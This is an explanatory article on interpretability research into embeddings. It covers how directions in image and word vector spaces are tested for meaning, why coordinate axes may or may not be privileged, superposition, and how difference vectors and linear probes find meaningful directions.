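# Interpretable directions in image and text embeddings: what they mean and how far the meaning extends

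## What is an embedding, and what would it mean for a direction in it to have a meaning?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network uses to represent an image, a word or a passage of text. The list may hold a few hundred numbers or several thousand. It is a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each number. Training tends to place similar things near each other in this space, so a computer can compare two photographs, or a photograph and a sentence, by comparing their vectors. Search engines and recommendation systems rely on these comparisons.

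Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in an embedding stand for. Researchers have found that moving through the space along certain straight lines corresponds to changes people can name, such as from green objects to red ones or from singular nouns to plural ones. Many other lines match nothing anyone has a word for. The idea that networks represent properties as directions is called the "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Those papers use it in rather different senses, so this section explains carefully what an embedding is and what would count as evidence that a direction in it means something.

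### How pictures and words become vectors

A digital image is already a grid of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. A network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights. The output of any layer can serve as an embedding. For text, the network starts by looking up a stored vector for each word or word fragment. Older models stop there, while newer ones mix in information from the surrounding words, so that "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". The information in the vector depends heavily on the training task, and four tasks matter most here.

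Word vectors are learned from which words occur near each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Word2vec, a small network from 2013, learns to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. GloVe compresses a table of how often each pair of words occurs together across a whole body of text. The two methods produce similar vectors. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), word-embedding models end up storing the strongest patterns in a normalised version of that co-occurrence table. These vectors are best known for supporting arithmetic on words, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Surprisingly, this still works when researchers delete the word pairs involved from the training text, which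 *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) tries to explain.

Training on labelled photographs corrects an image classifier until its last layer picks the right category. To get an embedding, researchers take the values from the layer before that, the penultimate layer. In VGG-16, a much-studied classifier with 1,000 output categories, this layer holds 4,096 numbers. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used the penultimate layer in all 162 models because it sits closest to the output and still combines conceptual with fine perceptual information.

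Self-supervised image models learn without labels. To train DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) cut two large and eight small crops from each picture. One part of the training pushes the network towards matching outputs for crops of the same picture, and another has it fill in the representation of small patches hidden from view. The main training set held about 1.7 billion images, selected from some 17 billion public Instagram pictures, and the largest model outputs 4,096 numbers.

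Contrastive image-text models use captions in place of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, has one network for images and one for text. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the same batch. Both networks output vectors of length 1, so images and captions lie on a shared sphere (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026), where a photograph can be close to the phrase "a red car". Newer methods such as *LeVLJEPA* (2026) train without mismatched image-caption pairs, but most image-text evidence so far comes from CLIP and its descendants.

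### Coordinates, directions and projections

A coordinate is one of the numbers in the list the model stores. Inside a network layer, people also call it a unit or a neuron. A direction is any vector of length 1 in the same space. Each coordinate has a direction along its axis, but almost all directions combine many coordinates.

The projection of an embedding *x* on a direction *d* is their dot product, *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*d*ₙ, which measures how far the item lies along *d*. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

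Suppose a toy model stores only three numbers per object, and suppose someone proposes *r* = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) as its "redness" direction. The tomato's vector is (4, 1, 1), so its projection is 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 3. The same sum for three more objects gives this:

| Object | Stored vector | Projection on *r* | Cosine similarity with *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | (4, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.71 |
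| Fire engine | (1, 3, −1) | 3 | 0.90 |
| Carrot | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 0.27 |
| Lime | (2, −2, 3) | −1 | −0.24 |

The projections sort the objects sensibly, with the two red objects at the top, the orange one in the middle and the green one at the bottom. No single coordinate gives this order. The first puts the lime above the fire engine, the second puts the carrot above the tomato, and the third does not separate the carrot from the lime. Rotating the axes would change the stored numbers but not the projections, because rotation preserves all lengths and angles.

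Position along one direction does not determine overall similarity. In the toy model, tomato ties with fire engine along *r*, but it is more similar overall to lime, the other fruit, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 against 0.43 for fire engine. The last two columns differ slightly because only projection depends on a vector's length. In CLIP, every vector has length 1, so this difference disappears.

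### Stored coordinates and derived dimensions

Much of the evidence for "interpretable dimensions" concerns axes that researchers compute from a model's embeddings. The model does not store these axes, so they are best called derived dimensions.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) ran 24,102 photographs of everyday objects through VGG-16 and kept the 4,096 numbers from the penultimate layer for each. They used these numbers to pick the odd one out from three images at a time, a task borrowed from psychology experiments. The pair with the largest dot product counted as the most similar, and the remaining image was the odd one out. They then fitted a much shorter description of every image to predict 20 million such choices. They required its values to be zero or positive, and mostly zero,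 because people find such descriptions easier to read. The fit started with 150 dimensions, and pruning reduced these to 70, which together accounted for 84 percent of the variance in similarity between images. People gave many of these dimensions labels such as "round", "green" or "food-related".

VGG-16 does not store the 70 derived dimensions, so to score a new photograph, the team had to fit a regression from the 4,096 stored coordinates to each dimension. The regressions explained more than 75 percent of the variance for every dimension and more than 85 percent for most, so each derived dimension corresponds fairly closely to some direction in the stored space. "VGG-16 has a roundness dimension" therefore means that a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates predicts a fitted score that people label "round", which is not evidence that a single neuron represents roundness.

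Similarities between the same images can be compared across any two networks, whereas a single neuron in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. Rotating the stored coordinates also leaves the similarities unchanged. For these reasons, the 162-model comparison by Mahner and colleagues starts from similarities too. However, the result depends partly on the analysts' choices, such as which images to include and how many dimensions to allow (50 per model in that comparison).

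Research on word meaning has long made this distinction. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) distinguishes between properties that a classifier can recover from all the numbers together and properties that a single dimension encodes directly, and treats encoding by a single dimension as the stronger test.

### Four tests of "this direction means P"

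Lee and colleagues argue that a claim linking a direction to a property, such as redness, is testable only once it names the model, the place in the model, the exact property and the data. Results can change with the data and with how the property is defined. GloVe's word arithmetic scored 75 percent on one set of analogies and below 30 percent on a larger set. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the readouts instead distinguished "mine" from "yours".

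Even with those four things fixed, the evidence for a direction's meaning can be weak or strong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence on six levels, from showing that a property is present in the representation to explaining the network's computation. A simpler scale of four tests is enough here.

The weakest is the top-items test, which involves sorting a collection by projection and checking whether the highest scorers share P. Most labels come from this test, and it is easy to pass. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried it on BERT, a Google language model that represents each sentence by 768 numbers. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top scorers or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from single neurons and 14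 percent of the randomly drawn sets, but also in 82 percent of the sets from directions chosen at random. This is partly because similar sentences cluster together in the space, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster with a theme. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent an embedding using a few directions from a large dictionary. Versions whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

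Looking only at the top-scoring items also leaves out most of the scale. In 2024 work by Mahner and colleagues, one VGG-16 dimension looked animal-related from its top examples, but cages and mesh also scored high on it, and some animals scored very low. The range test detects such mismatches by checking whether the projection follows measured P across all items, including low and middling ones. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states this requirement formally as a monotonic relationship between the projection and the presence of the property, meaning that more of one always goes with more of the other.

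A steady trend can still be specific to one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily as the activation of particular BERT neurons increased. This held for 27 percent of the neuron-word pairs in sentences from novels, 23 percent in passages from Wikipedia, and only 7 percent in both.

Even a trend that holds everywhere may reflect a different property. Ripe fruit is often red, so a ripeness direction would do well on a range test for redness if the collection were mostly fruit. The selectivity test therefore checks whether the projection stays the same when other properties vary and P does not. It can cover only the alternatives someone thought to measure. A cosine similarity near zero between the directions for two properties is weak evidence that the model represents them separately, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion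 from it. In a space of many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Lee and colleagues note that this observation weakened some earlier claims that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Even when two directions are perpendicular, their projections can be related. If the red items in a collection are also the ripe ones, the redness and ripeness scores will rise together.

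The strongest test is to intervene, and it has an input version and an output version. In the input version, the researcher changes P and nothing else in the image or text, then checks that the projection changes. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a concept direction using such pairs, which differ only in the value of one concept. Mahner and colleagues (2024) altered the colour, shape or background of photographs, and the scores on the matching dimensions largely changed as expected from the labels. Changing only one thing is difficult because, for example, a tomato recoloured green also looks unripe.

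In the output version, we change the projection, run the rest of the model and examine the output. This provides evidence about whether the model uses P, while all the other tests show at most that someone can read P off the embedding. Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for language models, under which adding any positive multiple of the direction must make the attribute more probable without changing causally unrelated attributes.

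Something similar is possible for images if a second network turns embeddings back into pictures. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) swapped the colour channels of 1,024 photographs and found the rotation or reflection that best matched the swap in the embedding space of SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. Applying the same transformation to the embeddings of other photographs produced reconstructions with swapped colours. This is good evidence that the embeddings hold colour information in an orderly way, but the transformation acts on the whole space rather than moving embeddings along a single direction.

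Success on the output version does not guarantee that projecting onto the same direction will measure the property. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a vector added to an embedding and a vector used to read it are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of the same length. If the scale of one coordinate doubles, the matching entry of the added vector must double, while that of the reading vector must halve. The best direction for producing redness may therefore differ from the best direction for measuring it.

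Adding a vector to a language model's internal activations shifts many behaviours in the intended way on average, but Braun notes that on some inputs the same vector does nothing or has the reverse effect. Reporting only the mean can hide these failures, including a failure on the particular sentence someone cares about.

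## Does a single coordinate mean anything by itself?

Directions along the coordinate axes are the easiest to check for meaning, because the model already stores a number for each one. If coordinate 17 tracked redness, you could read a photograph's redness directly from it. Many coordinates in image classifiers match something people can name, though usually imperfectly. In other embeddings, including word vectors and CLIP's outputs, the training objective doesn't favor the coordinate axes over other directions, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. This difference between embeddings comes mostly from how the network uses the coordinates afterward.

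### What single units in image classifiers respond to

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to label the units of image classifiers automatically. Much of their work concerned AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer applies one filter at every position in the picture, so it produces a coarse map of values rather than a single number. High values mark where the filter matches.

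To say what those places contain, the team needed pictures with labels on individual pixels. They merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A single pixel can carry several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". They then scored every unit against every concept in three steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
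2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the region above that value.
3. Divide the number of pixels that are both in the marked region and labelled with the concept by the number that are in either. This ratio, summed over all pictures, is the "intersection over union".

Each unit takes the label with the highest score and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a unit's marked region covers 1,000 pixels, the label "red" covers 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The score is 200/3,800, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a red detector even though four-fifths of its region is not red. The threshold can also exclude accurate detectors of common properties. If a colour fills 20 percent of all pixels, a unit that marks only 0.5 percent of them scores at most about 0.025, even if every pixel it marks is that colour. Bau and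 colleagues found that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The score is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to confirming a particular unit's label.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the automatic labels with people's descriptions. For each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, three raters looked at the image patches that activated the unit most strongly and wrote a short phrase for it. Other raters judged whether the phrase was valid. The table counts the units that passed, by type of phrase. The last two columns give the share of "yes" votes that the human phrases and the automatic labels received for these units. The remaining units that passed had phrases for materials, parts or scenes.

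| Layer | Units | Units that passed | Colour | Texture | Object | Yes votes, human phrases | Yes votes, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

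Colour accounts for 36 of the 96 units in the first layer and only 12 of the 256 in the last, while the number of object units rises from 2 to 114. This fits the usual view that early layers in these networks detect simple local properties and later layers combine them.

Raters agreed less about textures, which are harder to name. In the first layer, human phrases for texture units got 68 percent yes votes, compared with 92 percent for colour units. By the last layer, texture units got 96 percent and colour units 100 percent. The automatic texture labels did much worse, with 26 percent in the first layer and 39 percent in the last. Some disagreements look like two descriptions of the same pattern. For one unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk".

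All of this evidence has the limits of a top-items test, because the raters looked only at the strongest patches and the overlap score counts only the top 0.5 percent.

Training also affects what a unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues found that almost no units detected colours in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs. They took this as a sign that units represent whatever the training task requires, but predicting likely colours requires the network to represent them. A simpler explanation is that the input contains no colour to detect, and that whatever the network infers about colour is spread over many units.

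Labels can also change when training continues. After an AlexNet trained on objects was trained further on places, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture, so the filter may have changed less than the label.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later reported many such units in networks other than AlexNet, including both image classifiers and image generators. It acknowledges that its method depends on these units emerging during training. In some embeddings, there is a simple mathematical reason not to expect them to emerge.

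### Why the axes can be arbitrary

Consider a model whose training depends only on dot products between embeddings. Contrastive training is the main example. For an image *x*, a matching item *x*⁺ and several mismatched items *x*⁻, a standard loss is

−log [ exp(*x*·*x*⁺) / (exp(*x*·*x*⁺) + Σ exp(*x*·*x*⁻)) ].

The loss falls when the matching pair has a larger dot product than the mismatched pairs. Now rotate every embedding by the same rotation matrix *Q*. Since *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix,

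(*Qx*)·(*Qy*) = *x*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qy* = *x*·*y*.

Applying the same rotation to every embedding changes no dot product, so the loss doesn't change either. If one set of embeddings minimizes the loss, so does every rotation of it.

Two objects are enough to show what this does to the coordinates. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each object, and that these happen to be its redness and its roundness. A brick is red but not round, and a tomato is both. Rotating by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

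| Object | Original (redness, roundness) | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Brick | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Tomato | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

The dot product of brick and tomato is 4 in both coordinate systems. But the new first coordinate is redness minus roundness, which is zero for the tomato, and the new second coordinate is redness plus roundness, both divided by √2. Few people would have a word for either. Redness no longer has its own coordinate, but the embedding has not lost any information about it, because projecting onto the direction (0.71, 0.71) still gives 2 for both objects.

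Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* for any loss that places no constraint on the embeddings and depends only on their pairwise similarities, which covers most contrastive methods. According to *CCAR* (2026), supervised contrastive learning, which uses category labels to choose the matching pairs, has the same rotational symmetry. The argument also applies to CLIP's shared space, as long as the same rotation acts on the image and text vectors.

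Word vectors have even more freedom. Models such as word2vec learn two vectors for each word, one for when it is the word in question and one for when it is a neighbour. Put the word vectors in the rows of a matrix *W* and the neighbour vectors in the rows of a matrix *C*. The predictions depend only on the table of dot products *WC*ᵀ. For any invertible matrix *A*,

(*WA*)(*CA*⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = *WAA*⁻¹*C*ᵀ = *WC*ᵀ.

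We can rotate, stretch or skew the word vectors without changing the model's predictions, provided that we adjust the neighbour vectors to compensate. For example, the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve that of every neighbour vector, these two words move to (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their cosine similarity rises to 0.6, but the model's predictions stay the same. The training objective therefore doesn't determine the axes or the angles between word vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) concludes that analysing the coordinates of word embeddings one at a time makes no sense, and that researchers must find interesting directions some other way, such as by subtracting "man" from "woman".

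This argument proves only that the loss does not determine the axes. Other parts of training, such as the starting weights, the method for updating them and the earlier layers, could still favour some axes over others, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

A related theorem concerns the data instead of the loss. Many researchers have hoped to train "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or size, without telling the model what the factors are. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. If two or more independent factors generate the images, then infinitely many other sets of factors, in which each factor is a mixture of all the original ones, would generate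 exactly the same distribution of images. A method that sees only the images cannot determine which set is the real one, and if its coordinates match one set, each of them mixes several factors from another.

The easiest case to picture is two independent factors that each follow a bell curve with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees makes each coordinate an equal mix of both factors, but the cloud looks the same.

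The theorem applies to arbitrary data and methods with no built-in assumptions. Labels can identify the factors, and so can assumptions about how the factors combine. For example, independent component analysis can recover them if they mix only linearly and don't follow bell curves. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, and that some models may naturally find the right factors. So when coordinates are meaningful, something other than the raw distribution of the data must have singled them out.

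### What happens when researchers rotate the axes

The earliest experiments seemed to support the view that the axes are arbitrary. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, and found the held-out images that most strongly activated individual units. The images for each unit had something in common, such as a curved stroke in the upper part of a digit. The images that most strongly activated random directions also had something in common. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

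This was a top-items test, judged by eye. The BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues later showed that random directions easily pass that test. Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with their overlap score. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts still had a detector. The count fell by 80 percent, whereas it would have stayed about the same if every direction were equally meaningful. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

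The contrast with Szegedy and colleagues probably arises because top-items tests are weak. In the rotated network, Zhou and colleagues found a direction whose top images looked like a very consistent set of heads, but its overlap score across the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

The rotation destroyed most of the labels but no information. Zhou and colleagues checked this by freezing the lower layers of an AlexNet, rotating their output and retraining the upper layers from scratch. The original network classified places with 50.3 percent accuracy. Retraining brought this to 51.9 percent without the rotation and 51.7 percent with it. The network therefore didn't need nameable coordinates to perform well in this case, and we cannot tell from a network's accuracy whether its coordinates mean anything.

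However, the effect of a rotation depends on where in the network it happens. Zhou and colleagues applied it just before a layer that begins with weighted sums, which can undo a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, instead rotated the values just before a non-linear function. They started from a small image classifier with 92 percent accuracy, rotated one layer at a time, froze it and retrained everything above it. The network did not recover, and once they had rotated several layers, its error was about as high as if those layers had never been trained.

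The toy example shows why. The ReLU, a common non-linear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A very round object with no redness is stored as (0, 4). The 45-degree rotation takes it to (−2.83, 2.83), and the ReLU then turns this into (0, 2.83), the same numbers as the rotated tomato. Later layers therefore receive the same input for both objects, although only the tomato is red. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left both objects' numbers unchanged.

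So units beat random directions, at least in layers with a ReLU, but they may not be the best directions available. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for better ones in an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. They grouped images with similar activations and used the centre of each group as a direction. Then they scored both these directions and the units by how similar each one's top five images were, using a measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements for early layers. The 256 group directions scored higher on average than the 256 units. They also did better in a test that used images with middling activations, and their advantage was largest when similarity was measured by average colour.

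This is evidence that some meaningful directions combine several coordinates, but the comparison slightly favored the groups, because the method starts by grouping similar images and the score rewards similarity. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between groups and units in untrained networks, so part of the advantage does not depend on anything the network learned.

### What can give the axes a special status

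Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that something in the model treats differently from all other directions. The standard example is the ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. They argue that asking whether a unit is interpretable makes sense only where the basis is privileged. The convolutional units in AlexNet have a privileged basis, and so does the penultimate layer of VGG-16, which also applies a ReLU to every number. There is no privileged basis for word vectors or for a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The residual stream is less clear-cut in practice, as Brown and colleagues point to evidence that it contains unusually large values that line up with particular coordinates.

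Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether non-linear functions cause the alignment. In ordinary networks these functions always act along the stored coordinates, so one can't tell whether embeddings align with the functions or with the coordinates. Bird separated the two by building functions that act along tilted axes. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. To see where the embeddings gathered, Bird swept a cone through the space and counted how many fell inside it.

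After training, the counts peaked when the cone pointed along the tilted axes, but not when it pointed along the stored coordinates or random axes. Before training, there was no such pattern. No non-linear function acted just before the embedding, so the networks had learned the clustering, which was not a side effect of squashing the values. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from small networks trained on digits and tiny photographs.

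It is evidence about where embeddings gather, not what they mean. Bird's evidence about meaning is a few hand-picked examples. One axis separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. Other axes in the same network showed no comparable pattern.

Sparsity can also single out axes. It is commonly encouraged by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Rotating the axes raises the brick's penalty from 2 to 2.83 but lowers the tomato's from 4 to 2.83. Which axes give the lowest total penalty therefore depends on the data. If most objects are either red or round but rarely both, redness and roundness will get their own coordinates.

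Non-negativity works in a similar way. Rotating two items at (1, 0) and (0, 1) by even a few degrees gives one of them a negative coordinate. Wang and colleagues used this to fix the axes of contrastive models by applying a ReLU to the final output. Non-negative numbers cannot cancel in a dot product, so the model can make two mismatched images dissimilar only by making different coordinates non-zero for each. On average, about 90 percent of each image's coordinates became zero, compared with almost none in the ordinary model, and images that activated the same coordinate were much more likely to belong to the same class.

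They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the ideal coordinates are unique apart from their order and scale, and each one gives the probability that an image belongs to a particular hidden class. The most important assumption is that every hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. Such an image has a single non-zero coordinate, like the items at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and this fixes the axes. Real images share many properties across classes. According to *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026), these shared features cause conflicts during training that keep the coordinates from being fully interpretable.

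Requiring non-negative numbers is not enough to rule out rotation. Items well inside the positive region, at (3, 2) and (2, 3) for instance, can still be rotated a good deal before any number becomes negative. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text, using small versions of BERT trained on Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and a stored vector of 256 numbers for each word. One version only required the numbers to be non-negative. Another also had a penalty that encouraged what the paper calls coherence, meaning that the words that activate a coordinate should lie close together and each word should activate coordinates that behave similarly. Coherence is a topological idea because it forces the set of words and the set of coordinates to have a similar overall shape.

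A coordinate passed the first test if the language model Claude Opus 4.7 judged that its top ten words all shared a category. In the first training run, 81 of the 256 coordinates passed in the coherent version and none in the version that was only non-negative. Over five runs, the averages were 87.6 and 0. A second test, which used no language model, gave similar results. It counted coordinates whose top 20 words overlapped by more than half with some word's neighbourhood in an ordinary embedding. On average, 77 coordinates passed in the coherent version and 1 in the other. The coherent version was slightly worse at predicting missing words, with 52.4 percent accuracy against 53.3 percent.

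The 81 coordinates represent fewer than 81 different properties. Eight are labelled "years", eleven cover numbers, and many others are loose groups of verbs such as "past action verbs". The non-negative version's score of zero is also partly due to a strict rule. One of its lists contained Scotland, Australia, Wales, Cardiff, Ireland, Virginia, India and Pennsylvania, but failed because it also included "moving" and "located". Gaukstad and colleagues say that if they had counted such near misses, almost all the coordinates in the coherent version would have passed. The test also uses only each coordinate's top items, again with no comparison against random directions. Still, the difference between the two versions is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the training objective must do more than keep the coordinates positive if it is to organise them.

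It is less clear why non-negativity helped so much in the image models of Wang and colleagues and so little here. One possible reason is that contrastive training, unlike training to predict missing words, pushes the dot products of mismatched items towards zero, which spreads the items out to the edges of the positive region.

Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's values during training, appears to weaken the special status of the axes. Zhou and colleagues found that it considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while raising accuracy from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its internal axes more easily as it learns, though they did not test this directly.

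### Why coordinates can still mix several meanings

Even in a privileged basis, many units respond to several unrelated things. In GoogLeNet, another classifier that Zhou and colleagues dissected, one unit responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Counts of detectors partly hide this, because Network Dissection gives each unit only its highest-scoring label.

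The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has coordinates and so cannot give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand completely. They trained it to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them using a ReLU. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

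In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose that one of the five lies exactly along the first axis. The five features then add the following amounts to each coordinate:

| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first coordinate is the best possible measure of feature A, but it also rises when B or E is present and falls when C or D is. The second coordinate responds to four features. Rotating the axes cannot fix this, because there are five features and only two coordinates.

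The interference seldom matters. If each feature appears in 10 percent of inputs, independently of the others, any two appear together in only 1 percent. When only one feature is present, the ReLU can remove the small false readings of the others. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so a layer with thousands of units has room for far more features than units.

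According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the coordinates, while superposition forces them out of alignment. This would explain the mixed results in image classifiers, where some units each detect one feature, others are polysemantic, and some directions between the units look more meaningful than the units themselves. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that a good deal of it does, since they look for more directions than there are coordinates.

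### Do separately trained networks end up with the same coordinates?

If training favours certain axes, two networks that start from different random weights should develop similar units, though in a different order. Researchers can test this without deciding what any unit means, by pairing the units of two networks so that their responses to the same images correlate as strongly as possible.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a version of this test that allows partial matches, so that it works for networks of different sizes. They then gradually rotated the axes of one network. The correlation was highest with the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This held for networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images. If the coordinates were arbitrary, rotating them would have made no difference.

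Brown and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion from a similar pairing test. They expected very wide networks to converge on the same units, since random differences in the starting weights should matter less, but the correlation barely changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest width, pairs of trained networks matched less well than pairs of untrained ones. The match improved a lot when two networks shared their first two blocks of layers and only the rest were trained separately, so a network's axes seem to come partly from its early layers.

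The two sets of results are compatible. Khosla and Williams found that the stored axes were better than random rotations, while Brown and colleagues found that networks do not arrive at one common set of axes. A label for unit 138 in one network is therefore a poor guide to unit 138 in another, and the second network may have no close equivalent. A good match also does not imply a meaning. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units do not appear to stand for anything people would recognise, yet networks still rely on them to do their tasks.

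## How are meaningful directions found?

An embedding space has infinitely many directions, and in spaces such as CLIP's, the training objective does not single out any set of axes as the meaningful one. Researchers therefore need another criterion for finding meaningful directions, which can come from labelled examples or from a statistical pattern they expect such directions to show. The five methods in common use differ mainly in this criterion.

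### Difference vectors and linear probes

The most direct method starts from a property someone has already named. Researchers collect embeddings of items that have the property and items that lack it, ideally in pairs that differ in nothing else, such as the same mug in red and in green. Subtracting the average of the second group from the average of the first gives a difference vector. In word arithmetic, the step from "man" to "woman" is a difference vector from a single pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of differences that are specific to one pair.

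A linear probe uses the same examples differently. Training adjusts a weight vector *w* and a number *b* until *w*·*x* + *b* is close to 1 for items with the property and close to −1 for items without it. One version minimises the sum of squared errors. Another common one, logistic regression, maximises the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels. In both, *w* gives the direction.

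The two approaches can disagree, even on perfect data. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each object, and we have a mug and a bus, each in red and in green:

| Object | Stored vector | Projection on difference direction (1, 0) | Projection on probe direction (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | (3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Green mug | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Red bus | (7, 5) | 7 | 1.41 |
| Green bus | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

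Changing either object from green to red adds (2, 0), so the difference vector lies along the first axis. But the first number also rises with size, enough that the green bus scores higher on that axis than the red mug. The least-squares probe, with *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1, subtracts the effect of size and separates the colours perfectly.

So the difference vector describes how recolouring changes an embedding, while the probe describes how to measure colour. This is an example of the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between vectors to add to an embedding and vectors for reading a property from it. The difference vector is probably the better starting point for editing embeddings, and the probe for sorting a collection by colour.

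Both methods depend on the examples. If every red item in the collection is a fruit and every green one is a vehicle, the resulting direction may separate fruit from vehicles rather than red from green. A probe with many coordinates can also fit its training examples by chance. With 4,096 coordinates, it can almost always split 4,000 images perfectly into two groups, even if the groups were assigned at random. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is measured on items that weren't used in training.

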